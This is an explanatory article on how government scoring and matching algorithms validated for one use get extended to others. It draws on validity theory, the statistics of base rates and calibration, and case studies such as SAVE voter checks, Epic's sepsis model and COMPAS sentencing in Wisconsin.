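# Scope Creep in Government Algorithms: How Tools Validated for One Task Are Extended to Others, and How New Uses Could Be Re-authorized

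## What it means for an algorithm to be validated for a use

Scope creep, also known as function creep, is the growth of a system's use beyond what an agency approved, without a new decision that the evidence justifies the new use. Governments use many algorithms to score, match or rank people, and a tool that works in one office is often adopted by another. For example, US agencies use the federal system SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025, election officials also began running state voter rolls through it. The Department of Homeland Security was still urging states to do so in July 2026, although some state officials had found faulty data in the system, according to ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026). In September, the Supreme Court allowed use of the system,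 which Trump administration officials had overhauled, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

Years of checks on benefit applicants provide some evidence about how well an algorithm works, but whether they show that the same check works on voters depends on what people mean by "validated".

### From a record to a decision

Most administrative algorithms work in much the same way. Software takes in records, such as earnings, addresses or dates of birth, and produces either a score (a number that estimates how likely something is) or a match (a finding that two records belong to the same person, or that a person has a certain status). A cutoff turns this output into a flag. Then an official acts on the flag, or the action follows automatically under a rule.

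Suppose a housing-benefit office has 10,000 claimants. Its model, trained on the files of past investigations, scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the chance that the office is paying too much. Overpayment is the model's target, the outcome it learned to predict. The office's real concern is fraud, but its files record only overpayments, many of which come from honest mistakes. Overpayment is therefore a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one the agency cares about.

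The office opens a file whenever the score passes 80, a threshold that nothing in the data dictates. If the office lowers it to 60, caseworkers will find more overpayments but also investigate more false positives, meaning claimants the model flags although the office is paying them the right amount. Simple data matching has false positives too, and it usually has a less visible threshold, because somebody had to decide how closely names and birth dates must agree before the software treats two records as the same person.

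The base rate is the share of a population that has the condition the agency is looking for. If a benefits office is overpaying 300 of its 10,000 claimants, the base rate of overpayment is 3%. When the condition is rarer, the software has fewer people to flag correctly and more to flag by mistake. An agency can therefore move a tool to a new group without changing the code and get a list with a much larger share of mistaken flags.

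Validation is evidence that a system's output is accurate enough for one stated use and measures what that use requires. The housing office could gather this evidence by drawing a random sample of claims, including some the model did not flag, having caseworkers check all of them thoroughly, and comparing the results with the scores. A good result would support opening files at a threshold of 80 in that office, for claimants like those in the sample. Most disputes about reuse are about how far such a result applies beyond those conditions.

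### Evidence supports a use, not a test

Psychologists and courts faced this problem with written tests long before agencies had predictive software. Duke Power, an electricity company, used intelligence tests to choose employees for its higher-level jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against the practice because the tests disproportionately excluded Black workers and the company had no evidence that they were related to job performance. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A year later, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California barred the use of IQ tests to place Black children in classes for pupils whom schools then labeled "educable mentally retarded". The school district argued that a child who scored below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons.

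Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, uses both cases to explain why specialists reworked their concept of validity from the 1970s onward. She argues that the IQ test in California might have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other context, but nobody had shown that it could identify which children would fail to benefit from a regular classroom, which is what the schools were using it to decide.

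In 1946, the measurement specialist Rulon wrote that nobody can call a test valid except for some purpose. This is now the professional norm. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly since 1966 by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, sets it out. Under the 2014 edition, evaluators judge the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, not the test itself, and the edition treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as an error. For example, good evidence that a mathematics test works for placing students in their next course does not justify using the results to hold students back a year or to grade their teachers.

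AERA, APA and NCME also specify who must justify a new use. The developer must state the intended uses and population, supply evidence for them, and warn against misuses that are easy to foresee. Anyone who interprets the scores in a way that this evidence does not cover, such as a tax office that adopts a housing office's score for its own purposes, must justify the new interpretation and, if necessary, collect new evidence.

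Evidence for a new use can include studies from similar settings. How much fresh evidence is needed is a matter of professional judgment, and higher stakes may call for more. Making the borrower responsible for this evidence is awkward in government, because the borrower usually knows least about how the developer built the tool and may have borrowed it to avoid the cost of a study.

A norm for exams does not formally bind an algorithm, but the two are closely alike, since in both cases a fixed procedure turns facts about a person into a number and an institution acts on it. Governments already accept the norm for one family of their own scoring tools, the tests they use to select staff. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) is guidance for people who build and check those tests. Most of the differences between exams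 and algorithms make reusing algorithms riskier. People know when they are sitting an exam, but they seldom know that software is scoring records they handed over for another reason, so they are unlikely to notice when its use changes. NCME members who answered the survey in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025) asked for the next edition to address machine learning and automation.

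Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a way to put the principle to work. Whoever proposes a use writes out the argument that leads from the raw responses to the action, with every inference and assumption in it, and then examines whether each one is plausible. The housing office's argument might run like this:

- The earnings records are correct and up to date.
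- A higher score goes with a higher chance of overpayment.
- That relation holds for this year's claimants as well as for the people in the old files.
- A caseworker who opens a wrongly flagged file will see the mistake.
- The money recovered is worth the trouble to people who did nothing wrong.

Suppose the office now suspends payment as soon as a flag appears. Its evidence about the records and the score is as good as before. But no caseworker looks at the file before the rent money stops, so the office can no longer assume that mistakes will be caught, and it has to weigh the harm again. Shepard likes this approach because it focuses effort on the claims that matter most. It is also fair to agencies that want to reuse a tool, since they can keep the evidence that still applies and test only what the new use has called into question.

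Some specialists think that use has no place in the concept of validity. They object to Samuel Messick's 1989 definition of validity as one overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions" that people base on scores. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that this definition combines two questions that should be kept separate: what a score means, and whether anybody should use it for a given purpose. In his example, strong evidence that a biology exam covers the biology curriculum does not show that a state should award diplomas based on it. He adds that no one has ever produced the single integrated judgment that Messick described. He would leave the question of use to program evaluation, which has established methods for weighing needs, costs and the interests of the people affected.

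Part of Shepard's answer is that experts taught courts, officials and the public to understand "valid" as "adequate for its purpose". She regards a retreat to a narrower technical meaning as a bait and switch.

This debate matters less for a public agency than its intensity suggests. Cizek also wants a separate justification for each intended use, and he holds that a sound interpretation of the score is necessary for any use but never sufficient. Separating what a score means from whether a use is justified helps show who should answer each question. A statistician can find out whether a score still tracks overpayment in a new group of claimants, but people who answer to the public should decide whether a flag should cut off someone's rent support. Shepard's worry about language still applies well to government, however. If an agency tells a judge that its tool is "validated" and means only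 that the score predicts something, the judge will probably take it to mean much more.

### The five parts of scope

If evidence applies to a particular use, someone has to write down what that use is. Five things define the use and together make up the system's scope: the decision, the population, the outcome, the data and the consequence. Each can change without the others, as the housing office's score illustrates.

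| Part of scope | What the approval settles | A change to it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the agency uses the output to decide | The office also uses the score to choose who gets an emergency loan |
| Population | Whose records go through the system | The office starts to score people who claim disability benefit |
| Outcome | What the output predicts or detects | Staff read a score for overpayment as a score for fraud |
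| Data | Which records the system draws on | Bank records replace the earnings reports that employers send |
| Consequence | What happens to a person after a flag | A flag that used to prompt a phone call now suspends payment |

Of these, only a change of data is sure to come to the attention of the people who maintain the software. A manager can change the decision or the consequence with a memo, and staff can change the outcome the score is taken to predict by habitually calling it a "fraud score". Engineers who monitor the model for faults would see nothing unusual. Several of these changes also tend to happen at once. Extending SAVE from benefit applicants to voter rolls changed the population, the decision, and the consequences a person could face from a wrong answer.

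It can be hard to tell whether a use has changed enough to need new validation. Claimants differ somewhat from year to year, for example, and no sensible rule would require a new study each time. Approvals can also be too vague to set a limit. If an agency approves a tool "to support program integrity", it has specified none of the five parts, so almost any later use will fall within the approval and will not count as scope creep.

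### When growth counts as creep

Agencies regularly change how they use their systems, often for the better, so a definition of function creep has to explain why some changes deserve a pejorative name. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analyzed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

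The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. A "transformative" change makes the system do something different in kind. "Imperceptibly" is in the definition because such a change tends to look like ordinary growth, such as one more data field this year and access for one more agency the next. Koops notes that the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth. This makes the change "contestable", since people who accepted the original system never had the chance to argue about the new one and might reasonably have refused it.

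Koops also uses this to distinguish function creep from innovation. A system can change in kind without creeping if those responsible acknowledge the change as a transformation that needs discussion. Calling something function creep therefore criticizes a change as well as describing it, because the speaker is claiming that the change should have been debated first and is asking for that debate.

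Koops's definition of function creep, which requires a change to be imperceptible, may not cover the use of SAVE on voters, because a federal department promoted that use in public and the Supreme Court considered it. The use can still be scope creep if no one has shown that the tool works for its new purpose. Open debate and evidence are separate safeguards, and an agency can provide either one without the other.

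Arif Kornweitz, a researcher in critical studies of AI, makes a more radical objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. He rejects the assumption that systems have a clear function from which they occasionally stray. He argues that developers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, and that an access gate that later records attendance, or checks whether workers are wearing masks, is doing what flexible technology does. He calls function creep "the modus operandi of any algorithmic system". In his view, treating it as an exception flatters the people in charge by implying that they had control to begin with, and hides the question of who decided what counted as the proper purpose.

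One of his examples involves no change of function. The UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to the intelligence services. Palantir had no access to personal data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would now suspect them of feeding data to American agencies. The danger came from an imagined use. That is a good reason to consult those affected before an announcement, but "creep" is a very loose word for this case, and no validation study could have helped.

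His other main example is stronger, and it favors reuse. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that scored patients' health risks and found that it used the cost of past care as a proxy for need. Black patients received lower risk scores than white patients who were equally sick, because less money is spent on their care. The researchers discovered this by using the system's data for a purpose its designers had not planned. They did not use it to make decisions about patients, so the case does not justify an agency that reuses a system to make decisions about people. But it is an argument against any rule that would limit a system and its records to their original purpose.

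"Any algorithmic system" is too strong, because a model that predicts one outcome from a fixed set of records is much harder to repurpose than a camera network. But if Kornweitz is even partly right, an agency that waits for someone to notice creep will usually notice it late, so reviews should be routine. He quotes a similar remedy from Koops, which is to regularly assess what the system is doing, discuss the effects of possible creep, and justify or correct any change that has happened.

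Kornweitz is more wary of building the limits into the software. Two other legal scholars, Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, have proposed that predictive policing systems should pause when a new use may conflict with the original purpose, until a person clears it. A pause protects people whom the system might wrongly flag, but it can also hurt people who need the system to run, such as an applicant who cannot get identity papers until the data go through.

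## Why accuracy measured in one use does not carry over to another

Officials who review a system's uses, as Koops recommends, need to know why a tool that passed its tests could be failing now. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data the tool was tested on and the data it is now used on. A tool can also be less accurate without any such shift if an agency uses its existing score to answer a new question.

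### Rarer conditions and false alarms

Two numbers describe how a yes-or-no tool performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. An official with a list of flagged people wants a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people on the list who have the condition.

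Call the base rate *p*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*, and suppose the tool scores *N* people. Of these, *N* × *p* have the condition, and the tool flags *s* × *N* × *p* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *p*) do not have it, and the tool flags *f* × *N* × (1 − *p*) of those. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and *N* cancels:

PPV = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

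A tool might have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. One agency might use it on 10,000 people it already has some reason to check, while another runs it on a million members of the public.

| | People already under review | General public |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Base rate | 20% | 0.1% |
| People with the condition | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags (90% of them) | 1,800 | 900 |
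| People without the condition | 8,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrong flags (5% of them) | 400 | 49,950 |
| All flags | 2,200 | 50,850 |
| PPV | 82% | 1.8% |

Four in five flags are right in the first agency but only 2 in 100 in the second, even though the tool's false positive and false negative rates are the same in both. For half of the second agency's flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or one wrong flag for every 1,110 people without the condition.

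The AUC does not reflect this. It is the chance that the tool scores a random true case above a random other case, with ties counting half. Here the tool flags the true case and not the other in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of pairs. In another 14%, it flags both or neither, which is a tie. The AUC is therefore 0.855 + 0.07 = 0.925. The base rate is not part of this calculation, so the AUC is the same for both agencies, and a vendor could truthfully quote it to the second.

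This calculation assumes that the tool's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same in the new use, which may not be true. Messier records in the new group would make the result worse, and cleaner ones would improve it. But cleaner records can't easily make up for a very low base rate. States have this problem when they run whole voter rolls through SAVE, because nearly everyone on a voter roll is a citizen.

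### A different mix of people

A new use can also change the mix of characteristics among the people a tool assesses, without changing the chance of the outcome for people with the same characteristics. This is called covariate shift.

Suppose the housing office from the previous section has a model with one input, whether a claimant changed jobs in the past year. The office is overpaying 10% of those who did and 1% of those who did not. Half of its 10,000 claimants changed jobs, and the model's AUC is 0.72. The office then applies the model to 10,000 retired claimants, of whom only 2% changed jobs. The risk is still 10% for those who changed jobs and 1% for the rest, so every prediction remains correct. Yet the AUC falls to 0.58, because the model now gives almost everyone the same score and can rarely rank one claimant above another.

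*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease. The median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build the models and 0.64 in new patients. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the figure for new patients to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another. The same models would have scored somewhat higher in a more varied group.

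### When the same record means something else

Concept shift is more serious because the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, so two people with identical records, one in the old setting and one in the new, have different risks. A blank "employer" field might often mean that a housing claimant has left out a job, but it usually means that a disability claimant has no job. A model trained on housing claims would flag a large share of disability claimants.

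A model's accuracy sometimes depends on how an institution handles people rather than on the people themselves. Van Calster and colleagues describe an image-recognition model for hip fractures, trained on X-rays from several sites. Its AUC on held-out images was 0.78. When the researchers compared fracture patients only with others of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the images by scanner and by how urgently staff had ordered them, it was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from how hospitals handle patients whom staff already suspect of having a fracture, and another hospital may handle them differently.

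A tool can lose accuracy over time as well as when it is moved to a new place. EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% for patients in Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, when 4.1% died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate of 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 over those years and 317,292 operations because it still ranked riskier patients above safer ones. Checking only the AUC would therefore have missed the growing error in the predicted percentages.

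Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, is usually the first aspect of a model's accuracy to worsen in a new use. Van Calster and colleagues report this, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) also finds that calibration is the aspect more likely to worsen. This is a problem for an agency that uses a score threshold, because when scores drift, different people end up above it. Better data can also make predictions worse, for example when a model trained on claimants' self-reported earnings, with all their omissions, is given accurate bank records.

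### A score for the wrong outcome

A score may predict its original target well and still mislead people who use it for another purpose, because they care about a different outcome. The best-documented example is the health algorithm that Kornweitz cites. American hospitals use it and similar commercial scores to choose patients for programs that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, companies and hospitals apply such scores to roughly 200 million people a year.

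In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm whose target was patients' medical spending in the next year. They had its inputs, scores and target, as well as data on what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely get. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted spending fairly for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

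Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia. At the score that put patients into the program automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understates their need relative to white patients. Had the hospital replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

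Spending was a defensible target, since the program aims partly to save money and spending data are plentiful. To test how much this mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same data with different targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. Yet each model predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well, so a conventional accuracy check would not have shown this difference. Doctors' judgment did little to correct the problem. When the developer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%, with no new statistical technique.

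The same score would work well for an insurer setting next year's budget. It fails only when someone uses it to measure sickness, and no test against spending could detect that failure.

A score may also mostly measure something simpler that correlates with its target. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test for this problem and applies it to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, using records from Broward County, Florida. Earlier researchers had found that models of reoffending rely heavily on age and prior offenses, which raises the question of whether such a model does more than flag young defendants. The test covers only this aspect of validity, and not, for example, whether re-arrest is a good stand-in for reoffending.

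### The same threshold with a harsher consequence

Here the data, the people and the outcome can all stay the same. What changes is how much a mistake hurts. Let *H* be the harm of acting against someone who does not have the condition, and *M* the harm of missing someone who does. If a person's risk is *p*, acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and holding back has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when the second is larger, which works out to:

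*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)

Suppose the housing office rates the harm of a missed overpayment at 9 and the harm of a needless phone call at 1. It should call anyone whose risk of having been overpaid is above 1/(1+9), or 10%. If the office then starts suspending payments instead of calling, a wrongful suspension could lead to someone losing their home. If it rates that harm at 36, the threshold should rise to 36/(36+9), or 80%. If the office leaves the threshold at 10%, it will suspend many people who are probably innocent, even though the model's accuracy statistics will be identical to last year's.

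The numbers assigned to harms are judgments, and people will disagree about them. An old threshold also depends on such judgments, and on the circumstances of the office that set it. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*, guidance from the US Justice Department, notes that there is little empirical advice on where to set cutoffs and suggests considering how many high-risk people an agency can supervise. A cutoff chosen that way reflects one agency's budget, and the next agency's budget will be different.

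### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals have tested the transfer of predictive tools more thoroughly than most public agencies, and one widely used tool was less accurate than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, whose records software runs in a large share of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores patients for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Researchers checked it against close to 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. The results appeared in 2021, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

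Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic defined the outcome its model was trained to predict. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and billing habits differ. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them, when an alert is least useful. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong; the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

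The accuracy of the first version of the Epic sepsis model varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

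Epic replaced the model in 2022. The new version learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis as its target (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that it outperformed the old version in all four (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

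| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The sepsis model has its highest AUC at MetroHealth, 0.07 above Oregon's, but its PPV is lower there than at Oregon because sepsis is more than three times as common among Oregon's patients. The difference in cutoffs between hospitals is more worrying. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. The cutoffs differed this much even after each hospital had tuned the model on its own patients.

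For the same patients and scores, measured accuracy also depends on how soon sepsis must follow a score to count. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis began within four hours, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 and only 2% to 4% of alerts were correct. Staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case.

The study may overstate the model's accuracy, because doctors were already seeing the alerts, and an alert may prompt the tests and antibiotics that count toward the definition of sepsis. It also does not show how the model works untuned, since every site had tuned it. Still, this is much better evidence than most buyers have. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025. TechTarget reported that a review by Northwell Health researchers found 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering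 34 sites.

### Criminal justice tools in new jurisdictions

Accuracy sometimes carries over to a new setting, at least in part. OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism), a tool built from Swedish national registers, estimates the chance that someone leaving prison will commit a violent offense. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested it on 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area and followed them for two years.

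The English data lacked education and income, and warnings that police officers had written on file had to stand in for psychiatric diagnoses. The tool still had an AUC of 0.71, about as good as that of rival tools, but actual reoffending was two to three times what it predicted. Within two years 43% had reoffended, against 21% in Sweden. Most of that difference probably came from the definition of reoffending, because the English study counted people whom the police suspected of a violent offense and the Swedish one counted only convictions.

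Resetting the tool's baseline risk fixed most of the problem without any change to the weights of individual factors. Beaudry and colleagues report similar results from the Netherlands and Tajikistan. Seena Fazel, who led the tool's development, is a co-author of the study, so an independent test would be useful. Even after the repair, at a threshold of 40%, the tool flagged 77% of those who reoffended and 46% of those who did not. Beaudry and colleagues consider this error rate tolerable if a flag brings harmless help such as treatment, but it would be very hard to defend as grounds for a longer sentence.

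The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges in many US counties use to decide whom to release before trial, was better prepared for new places because its makers expected it to be used in them. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. In that study, Severson and Ferguson examined 22,387 felony cases in the county, which contains Albuquerque, and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69, in line with an earlier local test. The PSA's accuracy was modest but did not collapse, except that its flag for violent crime worked poorly for Black defendants.

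The University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) extended the test to the rest of the state. About 92% of people in the lowest risk category stayed free of new criminal charges, compared with about 60% in the highest. The PSA was again less accurate for violent crime. A tool can therefore pass overall in a new place while one of its outputs fails there, either in general or for one group. This is a good reason to test each output that a judge will see.

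### Outcomes that nobody observed

Most of these tests lack outcomes for people who were detained, because a court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if it releases the defendant. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) reports failure rates for people released between 2016 and 2020. Advancing Pretrial describes another test of the PSA in Pierce County, where the jail held 36% of the people it booked. People with higher scores were more likely to be held, so the researchers had the least outcome data on the people the tool rated most dangerous.

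An agency wants to know the chance of an outcome given a person's record, but it can measure that chance only among people who were released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The two chances are equal only if the release decision depended on nothing outside the record that also predicts the outcome. But a judge may release a high scorer because a sister came to court and offered a spare room. People released for such reasons would tend to do better than the average high scorer, so the tool would look too pessimistic about the high scorers who were not released.

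The housing office has the same difficulty in reverse, since it investigates only the people it flags. Suppose it opens 400 files and finds 150 overpayments, a PPV of 37.5%. It cannot calculate sensitivity because it does not know how many overpayments are in the 9,600 files it left closed. The model catches half of all overpayments if those files contain 150, but only a tenth if they contain 1,350. The only way to find out is to open some of them at random. If the office checks 500 and finds eight overpayments, it can estimate that there are about 154 among the 9,600 and that sensitivity is near 50%.

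Even recorded outcomes may be distorted. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, points out that studies of risk tools usually measure reoffending by re-arrest or conviction. Many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do varies with local police resources. A tool can therefore seem more or less accurate in a new county because that county has more officers. According to the review, tests that use missed court dates are more trustworthy, because courts record those for everyone they release.

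Successful intervention also distorts the outcomes used to measure accuracy. If caseworkers phone everyone with a high score and the claimants correct their details, fewer overpayments follow and the model appears to have been wrong.

### What a local validation has to measure

Each of these losses is detectable, but no single statistic can detect them all. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of declaring a model valid once its AUC passes 0.7 or 0.8, cutoffs with no scientific basis.

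| Possible change | What to measure where the tool will now work |
|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the condition is in a random sample, and the PPV at the planned threshold |
| Mix of people | How the new group differs from the original one, and the AUC overall and within each large group |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | Predicted against observed rates in each band of scores, repeated over time |
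| Target | The outcome the agency cares about, recorded separately from the one the model predicts and compared between groups at equal scores |
| Cost of error | What a wrong flag and a missed case now do to people, and the threshold that follows |
| Missing outcomes | Results for people the agency would not otherwise have checked |

Rules of thumb call for a sample with at least 100 to 200 people in the rarer outcome group. At a base rate of 20%, an office could reach 200 cases by checking 1,000 people, but at 0.1% it would have to check 200,000, which few offices could afford. An office could spend less by checking a large share of the high scorers and a small random share of everyone else, then weighting each result by how unlikely the person was to be picked. The estimate of missed cases would be rough, because each one found among the low scorers stands for hundreds of others. Courts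 cannot use this method because they cannot release dangerous defendants at random, though researchers can learn something by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

It helps to run the tool silently first, recording its scores while staff work as before, so that its flags do not change the outcomes. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study could not do this with the new model because their staff already depended on sepsis alerts. An agency that is only considering borrowing a tool can do it, because its staff do not yet depend on the tool.

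The remedy depends on the failure. If the ranking still holds but the predicted percentages are wrong, as with OxRec, the agency can recalibrate. If the consequence attached to the score has changed, the agency needs a new threshold. If the score no longer ranks people, or ranks them by the wrong outcome, the agency needs to find a new model or decide not to use one.

Local results also go out of date. California requires its pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023) was the county's second attempt at validation and used records from July 2020 to January 2022. The report warned that the pandemic had very likely changed how many people were in the program and who they were.

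## A score is used for a decision it was not built for

A local validation shows whether a score still predicts its target in a new place, but not whether that target is what an official now needs to know. American judges, the federal prison service and Arkansas's human services department have each used a tool made for one decision in another, where a mistake could do people much more harm.

### From treatment plans to prison sentences

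Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded the company Northpointe in 1989 and built COMPAS for prisons, jails and probation offices. ProPublica's news investigation *Machine Bias* reports that staff answer 137 questions by interviewing a person and consulting criminal records. The software turns the answers into scores for the risk of reoffending and for nearly two dozen "criminogenic needs", such as addiction or unstable housing, that a treatment program might address. Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), presents the scores as help with placing, supervising and managing offenders.

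The older LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised), from Canada, has a similar purpose. The legal scholar Erin Collins points out in *Punishing Risk* (2018) that its developers went further and disavowed its use to "assist in establishing the just penalty".

Around 2000, a few states nevertheless began to include risk scores in the material that judges read before sentencing, and by 2018 more than twenty jurisdictions did so. Wisconsin's corrections department introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012. That year one of its officials, Jared Hoy, described the system as a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which staff could use the scores at every "decision point". One of those points was the presentence report, a background report on a convicted person that the department prepares for the judge. A department spokesman later told the Milwaukee journalist Bruce Murphy that such tools were suitable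 for presentence investigations as well as for classifying and supervising offenders.

When the report reached a judge, the questions, the software and the predicted outcome were the same, but the decision had changed from how to supervise someone to what sentence to impose. A high score that used to lead to more drug treatment or more frequent appointments could now lead to prison.

Wisconsin had little evidence for either use. New York had tested COMPAS on more than 16,000 people on probation and found its accuracy satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers in California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there was more favorable about general reoffending but not about violence. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own. All of this research measured how well COMPAS forecasts reoffending, which does not show whether judges who see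 the forecasts choose better sentences.

The difficulty is greater because COMPAS reports a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group, called a norm group. Northpointe drew this group from more than 30,000 assessments made across the United States in 2004 and 2005. In the manual's example, someone with a 4 looks less risky than 60% of the group and more risky than 30%. A probation office with too few treatment places can use a rank directly, because it has to decide whom to serve first. But a judge has only one defendant to consider, and a 10 does not show how likely that person is to reoffend. The score can also change if the agency picks a different norm group, even when nothing about the person has changed.

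The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' internal notice *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016) called comparison with a local population an important step. By then the department had used the tool statewide for more than four years.

### Two Wisconsin sentences

In February 2013 Paul Zilly came before a court in Barron County for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and the defense had agreed on a year in county jail. Zilly's scores put him at high risk of violence and medium risk of reoffending in general. Judge James Babler looked at the scores and said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the agreement and imposed two years in state prison.

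Zilly appealed, and his lawyer called Brennan as a witness. COMPAS was meant for planning treatment, and Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. "I wanted to stay away from the courts," he said. He had gradually softened on the question but still disliked the idea of a decision based on COMPAS alone. Babler then cut the prison term by six months, to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score.

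ProPublica's figures for Florida suggest that the violence score was a weak basis for the decision. In Broward County, only 20% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years. Northpointe disputes ProPublica's analysis.

The second case went to the state's highest court. Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The presentence report warned that such scores are "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence", but the prosecutor offered them as a factor in sentencing. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools. He sentenced Loomis to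 six years in prison and five more under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe keeps its formula secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in the report, that the score was only one factor among several, and that taking sex into account makes the forecast more accurate.

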